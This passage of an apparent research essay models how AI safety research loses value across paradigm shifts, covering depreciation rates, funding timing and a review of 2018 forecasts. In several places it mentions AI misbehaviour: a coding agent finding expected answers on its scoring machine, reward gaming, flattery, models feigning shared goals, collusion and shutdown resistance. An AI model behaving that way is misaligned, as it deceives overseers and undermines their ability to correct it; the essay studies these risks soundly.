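Reducing the general share from 100% to 90% sets the field back by about four months, but reducing it from 10% to zero sets it back by 1.2 years. A small increase in general knowledge therefore helps most in a field that has hardly any.

The distinction also limits the damage from repeated shifts. If every shift destroyed 60% of what was left, research would keep only 6% of its value after three shifts. But if 40% of all work is general, that 40% survives every shift, and the field can never fall more than 3.7 years behind. In a fast-growing field the two assumptions give similar results, because very old work is a small part of the total. With a shift every five years, the field's low points under the two assumptions differ by less than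 a year.

Nobody has measured what share of AI safety knowledge is general. So far, problem statements and concepts have mostly been general, and methods and tests less so, but the categories are not fixed. A shift can also make old knowledge useful again, as the latest one did with work on reward hacking. If the shift in the example destroyed 60% of the stock but also revived older work equal to 20% of it, the setback would be 1.5 years instead of 2.5.

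### New and easy problems

A new paradigm also changes which problems are left to solve. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing about the history of their field. Many described a cycle that repeats every few years. After a key paper introduces a new method, other researchers rush to apply it to every available task, which is easy and likely to succeed. One interviewee called this "picking the low-hanging fruit". Once the obvious applications run out, researchers turn to the method's flaws, such as bias or inefficiency, and some interviewees saw progress as stalled in this phase. The cycle restarts when somebody finds a better method.

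This is good evidence that a new method brings easy work, but weaker evidence that the easy work is valuable. Most interviewees regarded it as low-status, and one thought that people were writing prompts for chat models instead of doing something that might make a fundamental difference. But researchers also learned from the easy work which obvious ideas failed, and so where the harder problems were. The interviewees were mostly talking about making language systems work better, not safer, but safety research has had easy new problems too. For example, once chat models could use tools, researchers could learn a lot just by giving them harmful requests with and without tools.

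The formula P = a·ln K includes part of this effect. If a shift destroyed 80% of a stock of 1,000 units of work, the field would return to 200, where an extra unit is worth about five times as much in one of Cotton-Barratt's examples. This estimate assumes the problems that need solving again are as easy as they were the first time. It is also less reliable for more destructive shifts, because the logarithmic law fits very young fields poorly.

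The formula leaves out problems that did not exist before the shift. A model can include them by treating the field as two lists of problems, each with its own logarithmic returns. Suppose 4,000 researcher-years of useful work have gone into the old list and 50 into the new one, and each doubling of effort adds only a tenth as much progress on the new list as on the old. An extra researcher-year is then worth a/4,000 on the old list and 0.1a/50 on the new one, which is eight times as much. The advantage disappears once the new list has had 400 researcher-years of work. A field of 600 researchers could supply the remaining 350 in seven months if everyone switched, so the steepest returns after a shift may not last long.

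### Counting only the effort that is still useful

People who judge how neglected a field is by all the work ever done in it will overlook such opportunities. In the formula a/K for the value of an extra unit of work, K should include only the work that is still useful.

In the earlier comparison of two fields with 100 researchers each, the one growing at 5% a year had accumulated 2,000 researcher-years of work and the one growing at 25% had accumulated 400. Suppose a shift a year ago made useless 80% of the work the slower-growing field had done by then, while the other field lost nothing. The slower-growing field would now have only 478 useful researcher-years, so an extra year of work there would be worth nearly as much as in the faster-growing field, instead of a fifth as much.

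We can estimate the two counts for AI safety from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. It estimates that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and that this number has been growing by 21% a year, a continuous rate of 0.19. If growth had always been at that rate, cumulative effort would be 600/0.19, or about 3,150 researcher-years.

| Assumption about losses | Useful researcher-years | Value of an extra year |
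|---|---|---|
| None | 3,150 | 1.0 |
| Steady, δ = 0.03 | 2,720 | 1.2 |
| Steady, δ = 0.15 | 1,760 | 1.8 |
| One shift a year ago, φ = 0.6 | 1,590 | 2.0 |
| Shifts one and five years ago, φ = 0.6 each | 1,300 | 2.4 |
| One shift a year ago, φ = 1 | 550 | 5.8 |

The last column compares the value of an extra researcher-year with its value if no knowledge were lost. The row with two shifts roughly matches the arrival of pretrained language models in 2020 and reasoning agents in late 2024. With two such shifts, someone who counted all past work as still useful would underestimate the value of an extra researcher-year by more than half.

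The headcounts are rough estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research. The analysis assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded. A reader objected that the figure of about 50 people for 2015 was too high, and the analyst agreed. If the early figures are too high, so is the estimate of cumulative effort, and a larger share of the real total is recent than estimated. Correcting this would bring the two counts closer together.

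The historical total of work still matters for problems that nobody has solved. If researchers have put 1,000 years of work into a problem without success, it is probably hard, and a paradigm change doesn't remove that evidence unless it changes what makes the problem hard. It therefore makes sense to count all past work on problems that remain unsolved after the change, but only the work that is still useful where old solutions have stopped working.

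### Years or AI progress?

All the depreciation rates so far are per year, but safety research becomes obsolete because AI systems change. Research might therefore lose a fixed share of its value for each unit of AI progress, in which case the yearly rate would rise whenever AI progressed faster. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis for safety research.

Studies of other fields give the hypothesis some support. Caballero and Jaffe, in *How High are the Giants' Shoulders*, used patent citations to estimate that the rate of technological obsolescence rose from about 3% a year early in the twentieth century to about 12% in 1990, which does not fit a constant yearly rate. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues measured time in papers published and found a roughly constant half-life, which also fits the hypothesis, but the result depends on how they defined the half-life. It was roughly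 constant when they counted to the last time a paper's citations reached half their peak. When they counted to the first time citations fell to half, the half-life measured in papers grew longer over the decades. *Going beneath the shoulders of giants* (2019) also measured time in papers and found that half-lives in several fields stayed constant or lengthened.

AI progress has sped up, at least on some measures. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace at about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it, and says that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

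If safety research lost value at δ = 0.15 a year when the index was rising by 8 points a year, the loss rate was 0.019 per point. At the same loss per point, a rise of 15 points a year would increase δ to 0.28 and cut the half-life from 4.6 years to 2.5. In the steady model with g = 0.25, depreciation would then put the field 3.0 years behind instead of 1.9. If AI progress kept accelerating, the delay would keep growing.

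The acceleration may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it in three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, based on machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Research on coding agents might therefore be becoming obsolete faster than research on how models give advice.

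A point on the index is also a questionable unit. The forum post *General capability* objects that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. Even if the points were equal, a model could gain many of them without changing in any way that matters to a given safety result. Tests that become too easy probably lose value as capability rises, but a method can fail when developers change the training algorithm, even if the new model is no more capable.

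The hypothesis would be hard to test on data from 2024, because faster progress and a new paradigm arrived together. In Epoch AI's analysis, the best fit for the three accelerating measures used separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with a sudden jump between them. If many safety results stopped holding at that time, either the faster progress or the paradigm shift could have been the cause.

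A better test would compare chat models that improved at different speeds. OpenAI's score on the index rose 2.5 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024), while Anthropic's rose 10.8 points in the 11 months between Claude 2 (July 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). Researchers could repeat safety studies of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the later models and count how many findings still hold.

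| | Loss if δ = 0.15 per year | Loss at 0.019 per index point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 16% | 5% |
| Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 18% |

If findings lose value with age, those about GPT-4 should have lost slightly more than those about Claude 2, but if they lose value as AI progresses, the Claude 2 findings should have lost nearly four times as much. One pair could not show which explanation is right, because the index scores for these models have wide margins of error and the companies train their models differently. Researchers would need many pairs, including some from the period of reasoning agents, and would have to choose the findings before knowing which had lasted.

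## Can anyone tell in advance which safety research will last, and should the rest wait?

Researchers could avoid much of the loss from paradigm changes if they knew in advance which results would last. One attempt at such a forecast is now old enough to check. In 2018 Gauthier listed nine features of machine learning that might not last. Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike then gave each feature two ratings from 1 to 10, one for how much safety research relied on it and one for how likely it was to hold for general AI. Krakovna calls the ratings quick and intuitive in *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*.

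### Nine assumptions, eight years later

| Assumption | Krakovna and Leike in 2018 | Systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards | Useful for early work, easy to move beyond | Mostly holds |
| Systems learn by reinforcement learning | Relied on it strongly and expected it to hold | Lapsed in part, then returned |
| Data keep following the same pattern | Useful for early work, easy to move beyond | Holds for pretraining, not for agents |
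| Agents choose from discrete actions | Relied on it strongly but doubted it | Holds |
| Designers specify what each action does | Unsure how to interpret it | Fails for agents with tools |
| Systems learn by gradient descent | Much safety research does not depend on it | Holds |
| Models are parametric | Much safety research does not depend on it | Holds |
| Systems optimise separate tasks or objectives | Disagreed about how much they relied on it | Depends on the interpretation |
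| Systems use probabilistic inference | Unsure what the alternative would be | Holds loosely |

Krakovna and Leike would have been "very surprised" if general AI did not fit reinforcement learning, which they defined broadly as any framework in which an agent interacts with an environment and receives some kind of reward. This looked like a poor guess in 2020, because GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, but a good one by 2026, because developers had since used rewards to train InstructGPT and, much more heavily, reasoning agents. Gauthier's entry also included Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A language model fits this model if the state is all the text so far. But almost any system fits if the state can include that much, so the assumption does little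 to help predict which research will last.

Of the features that Krakovna and Leike relied on strongly, discrete action spaces were the only one they didn't strongly expect to last. An agent has a discrete action space if it picks each action from a list, such as the four directions in a gridworld, instead of setting a continuous quantity such as the angle of a steering wheel. Language models have one, because they choose each token from a fixed vocabulary. But this did little to preserve older safety methods. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10⁵⁰ ten-token commands are possible, far too many for a method that has to compare every action.

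The assumption that has most clearly failed is that designers specify in advance what each action does. The designer of a gridworld decides what happens when the agent pushes a box, but when an agent runs a program it has just written, nobody has specified the result. Krakovna and Leike took this assumption to mean that an agent cannot invent new actions. A language model's vocabulary is still fixed, but a model that can write and run programs can keep inventing new actions.

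Krakovna and Leike probably disagreed about separate tasks because they interpreted the phrase differently. Krakovna meant an agent that developers train from scratch for a specific task, which no longer describes the leading systems. Leike meant an agent with some objective, perhaps one as general as maximising human approval. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in a similar way four years later.

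The other features have mostly lasted. Developers still use gradient descent, which improves a model through many small adjustments. The models are still parametric, with a fixed number of adjustable values however much data they learn from. Most stop learning at release, though the agents that Silver and Sutton propose would keep learning. Data from a fixed collection of text keeps the same statistical pattern throughout training, but an agent's own actions change what it sees next. Language models calculate a probability for every possible next token, although few explicitly weigh hypotheses the way older probabilistic systems did.

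An audience member at the London session suggested a tenth assumption, that an agent is separate from its environment. Krakovna thought safety research relied heavily on this assumption and that it was moderately likely to hold. The assumption has become weaker, because a coding agent runs on the same kind of computer as the program that scores it and can sometimes find the expected answer there, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

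After eight years, only one of Gauthier's nine features has clearly failed. He expected most of them to be obsolete within decades, so he may still be right.

### What the list left out

None of the nine features on Gauthier's list concerns what a system learns from or how it communicates, and the two changes that mattered most after 2018 were in those areas. Developers began to get most of a system's abilities from human writing, and the systems began to work in ordinary language, so people could give them instructions and, later, read their reasoning. Dung and Mai (2025) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that models in the standard process learn most of their capabilities during pretraining, and that later training mostly draws these out. Anyone who compared GPT-3 with the list in 2020 would have found gradient descent, a parametric model, discrete outputs and separate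 training and deployment, and could easily have concluded that little had changed.

The list was also too coarse to predict some losses. Orseau and Armstrong's result on interruptions doesn't apply to InstructGPT because InstructGPT was trained with a policy-gradient algorithm instead of Q-learning. The list would not have shown that change, since both are reinforcement learning.

Gauthier was too pessimistic about at least one problem. He wrote that specifying rewards at scale would matter only if many of his features held, including at least the second through fifth. The fifth does not hold and the third holds only in part, but developers still struggle to write rewards that models cannot game, because the problem requires only a system that learns from a reward.

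Two people who read Gauthier's draft suggested that safety research might itself bring about a new paradigm. Gauthier thought some of it might, but suspected that such work was just better machine learning. Preference learning supports both views. It helped turn text predictors into chat models, and Dung and Mai point out that it is commercially valuable because it makes models more helpful.

Krakovna and Leike predicted better when they compared whole approaches. They contrasted human-in-the-loop methods, such as learning a reward from people, with methods for specific problems, such as penalties for side effects. They considered the first kind more general because it can address many safety problems at once, including ones nobody has thought of. The drawback was that it can be hard to tell when a system has received enough of the right human data. They saw good reasons to combine the two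 approaches, but preference learning, which belongs to the more general one, outlasted the exact side-effect penalty.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contains a similar bet that machine learning should be able to learn what users want, since it can pick up other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples. This assumption does not depend on a particular algorithm or kind of action, and it applies to chat models as well as game-playing agents. It is still unclear whether models can learn what users want accurately enough, since they can also learn to flatter.

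These successes are weak evidence of foresight, because Leike worked on preference learning himself and so helped bring them about. Another participant in the London session said that if there are many ways to build AI, the approaches with the most resources are the most likely to succeed. So when the people who control those resources predict that an approach will succeed, the prediction can come true partly because they back that approach.

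### Research that follows the dominant systems

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for foresight in the research literature. They used keywords to count how many safety papers from 2010 to 2018 mentioned each of 22 kinds of safety issue together with each of 14 kinds of technique or 10 kinds of artefact. To choose the artefact categories, a group of researchers from several disciplines first made suggestions independently, then revised them until they agreed.

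Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concluded that safety research does not anticipate enough. It arrived about five years late and concentrated on the dominant paradigms and a few broad issues, above all reliability and robustness. Papers linked the less common issues to very few techniques. For example, they linked adversarial attacks, which make small malicious changes to a system's input, only to neural networks. Many papers proposed defences against these attacks, but the researchers doubted that all of this work addressed plausible threats.

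Researchers also paid little attention to conversational systems shortly before these became dominant. Five kinds of artefact accounted for about 90% of recent mentions in AI research, and conversational systems were not among them. Journalists wrote about them much more often, probably because many people already used digital assistants. But news articles that touched on safety mentioned them slightly less often than news articles about AI in general.

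Hernández-Orallo and colleagues advise safety researchers to give more weight to how widely people use a kind of system than to how many papers discuss it. Anyone who had followed this advice in 2018 would have started studying conversational systems early. That is only one success, and it is easier to see in hindsight. The same advice would not have led researchers to reasoning agents before 2024, because hardly anyone was using them.

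Some of the gaps they found may not be real. For example, they found no connection between reinforcement learning and side effects, although Leike and colleagues had published a test of this in 2017 and Krakovna and colleagues had published a method in 2018. They acknowledge that their archive may not cover the places where such research appears.

If nobody can tell which systems are coming, it may be sensible to wait until they arrive before doing safety research on them.

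### Ord's case for waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a general argument for delaying work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He argues that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how to prevent it. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safer, then find that another risk mattered more, that policy would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord's argument implies that, other things being equal, the same work is worth more if people do it later.

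He makes exceptions for some kinds of early work:

- **Setting direction.** The earlier a movement corrects its course, the less effort it wastes.
- **Self-improvement.** Training and better organisation are useful for longer if they come sooner.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Work in stages.** Builders cannot start the second floor of a skyscraper before the first, and some research also has to happen in order.

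Ord is least sure about the last of these. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of two years at most, but preference learning took five years to get from robots and games to InstructGPT. If researchers had waited for chat models before starting, the method would have come too late to help create them.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Based on a survey of experts, he also expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. If obsolescence alone cut research to a tenth of its value over that time, δ would be 0.07 to 0.09, within the corrected range from Cook's answers about language-model research. But Ord also counted research on the wrong risk and research that others would have done anyway, so obsolescence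 would explain a smaller drop.

He accepted that some specific research has to come early, to find out whether a risk is credible, to attract academics or to keep a movement going. This makes his rule hard to apply. The 2017 gridworlds, for example, were specific research but also gave newcomers concrete problems to work on.

### When should a funder spend?

Cook and Corlouer turned the question of timing into a mathematical model. A single funder holds all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion in their estimate. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. Money that the funder saves grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. With their best guesses, the stock of research R changes according to

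dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R,

where x is the year's spending on research. Doubling x produces only 23% more research, so it is wasteful to spend everything at once. Influence loses value much faster, at a rate of 0.25. The two stocks together determine the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives in a given year, and the funder looks for the schedule with the highest chance of success over all possible arrival dates.

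The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. Some cells contain a range because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

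All these rates are higher than what the community was spending, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3% at most. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improved the outcome by 2% to 39%. When they allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best constant rate was 4% to 6%, though they call this result preliminary. In their model, a funder with less money should save more at first. Their estimate of the community's money included the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published.

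Depreciation probably has little effect on these figures. Cook and Corlouer varied several inputs one at a time, including the growth of savings and the returns to spending, but not the depreciation rate of research. A simpler version of the model gives an idea of its influence. Suppose the funder spends only on research, knows that AGI will arrive in ten years, and wants as much useful research as possible by then. If savings grow at a rate r and research output rises with spending to the power η, yearly spending should grow at the rate

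(r + δ) / (1 − η).

With r = 0.085 and η = 0.3, this gives the following schedules.

| δ | Growth rate of spending | Share of spending in the first five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 35% |
| 0.03 | 0.16 | 31% |
| 0.15 | 0.34 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 2% |

If the depreciation rate is 0.03, Cook's best guess, depreciation hardly changes the spending schedule. If the rate is 0.15, the funder should spend more than four fifths of the money in the last five years.

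Cook and Corlouer's alternative model comes closer to Ord's argument. In it, a funder builds up people, skills and trust, then uses them for direct work that loses value at a rate of 0.5. The best plan is to do most of the direct work around the time AGI is likely to arrive. If that is around 2040 or 2050, the funder should use at most about 3% of this capacity a year in the early years, compared with 5% to 10% if AGI is likely around 2030. Fast depreciation is only part of the reason, because unused capacity also grows by 40% a year at first, so the funder would gain a lot from waiting even if direct work lasted forever.

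### Waiting for an unknown date

Saving work for the last few years is much easier if one knows when they are. Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. In *Broad Timelines*, he also argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world. He thinks this uncertainty should affect individual plans and, even more, the mix of work that people take on together.

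A rough calculation shows how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose a team can do a piece of specific research now or in five years, δ is 0.15, and AGI will arrive in either 3 or 15 years. Research done now will keep 64% of its value if AGI comes in 3 years and 11% if it comes in 15. If the team waits, its research will be worth nothing if AGI comes in 3 years and will keep 22% of its value if it comes in 15. With even odds, the team can expect to keep 37% of the value on average by working now and 11% by waiting. Waiting is better only if the chance of early arrival is below about 16%.

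Depreciation gives the team a reason to wait, but it also makes any research done in the next few years nearly worthless in the late case, so most of the stakes are in the early case. If the team were saving money that grew by 8.5% a year, the threshold would rise to about 27%. The threshold would be lower in a growing field, because the field would have done less research by the earlier date and an extra piece would matter more then.

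### Will another shift come in time to matter?

Waiting for the next paradigm also makes little sense if it will arrive too late to affect human researchers. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), argued about this with a commenter on one of his essays. Wentworth believes that nearly every research field has a hard central problem, which somebody eventually solves with a particular paradigm. Until then, he thinks, progress on smaller problems is unlikely to carry over to that paradigm, because researchers are working within one that cannot solve the central problem. He finds it extremely obvious that AI safety will go through such a paradigm change before superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

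The commenter replied that many fields, including medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess, advance mainly through small improvements that work well together. In machine learning, for example, developers can combine better training data with a better architecture or faster hardware, and each adds to the benefit of the others. The commenter agreed that paradigm shifts had sometimes made a lot of earlier work in these fields useless, but said this didn't happen very often and might not happen in AI safety until AI systems had taken over the research.

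Wentworth answered that people could not safely hand over the research without first solving most of the problem. AI systems might produce safety research that looks good to a human reader but fails for more advanced systems. To notice this, the reader would have to understand what carries over from one paradigm to another. The commenter thought people could instead test an AI system's judgement on other kinds of work, and estimated that careful use of current methods might reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, which is still very large, or considerably lower.

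A mechanical engineer said the two views might suit different kinds of work. In a new product such as a surgical robot, the hardest part is usually working out the requirements, and if those are wrong, even the best design will be wrong. In a standardised field, where engineers know the requirements, progress consists of many small improvements. AI safety is more like the surgical robot, because nobody knows exactly what a superintelligent system would require.

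The two recent shifts give each side some support. Linear probes and preference learning carried over, as the commenter's account would predict, but all three paradigms used neural networks, so neither shift was as drastic as the one Wentworth expects. The disagreement affects how long human research needs to last. If AI systems take over the research in a few years, most of today's work has to last only until then. At the rates used earlier, work less than about three years old at that point would contribute more than it would if knowledge never lost value. The knowledge people need to check the AI systems' research would have to last longer.

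### Spreading effort across paradigms

Even if researchers cannot predict the next paradigm, they can avoid relying entirely on the present one. Dung and Mai study the related problem of whether different alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk remains 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

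Dung and Mai checked seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people, another AI system, or a supervisor weaker than the model. The same five conditions might make all three fail, and Dung and Mai attribute this overlap partly to the standard training process the three rely on. If developers abandoned that process, all three could become obsolete at once.

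The techniques with the fewest weaknesses depart furthest from standard training. Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AI systems to solve, and the systems then learn from the combined result. Both would probably make AI more expensive or less capable, so companies have little reason to adopt them. Dung and Mai's comparison is exploratory and not entirely consistent. Their table counts iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion between AI systems, but their text describes it as possibly prone to both.

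Logarithmic returns lead to a simple rule for dividing effort. If the present paradigm will last with probability 1 − p and a known alternative will replace it with probability p, expected progress is highest when the useful research on each is in proportion to its probability. At δ = 0.15, AI safety has an estimated 1,760 researcher-years of useful work. Suppose that all of it concerns the present paradigm and that the alternative has had only 50. An extra year of work on the alternative is then worth more if

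p/50 > (1 − p)/1,760,

which is true whenever p is above 2.8%. This is a strong argument for spending at least a little on alternatives. It assumes, however, that a doubling of effort achieves as much on a system that does not exist as on one that researchers can test. If it achieves only a tenth as much, p has to be above 22%.

To apply the rule, someone must also name the alternative paradigm. Gauthier and his readers thought hard about what might change, but none of his nine features would have led a safety researcher in 2018 to prepare for language models. A 20% chance of a new paradigm might consist of twenty possibilities of 1% each, few of which would be worth a dedicated research programme. General research avoids this problem because it is useful in all of them.

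Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve for when conditions change. For example, it is unclear whether current training methods will produce systems that resist shutdown. If they do, developers would benefit from having another way to train agents, and some researchers are already designing agents that would not resist. Researchers also have to test reserve methods on new models to know whether they still work.
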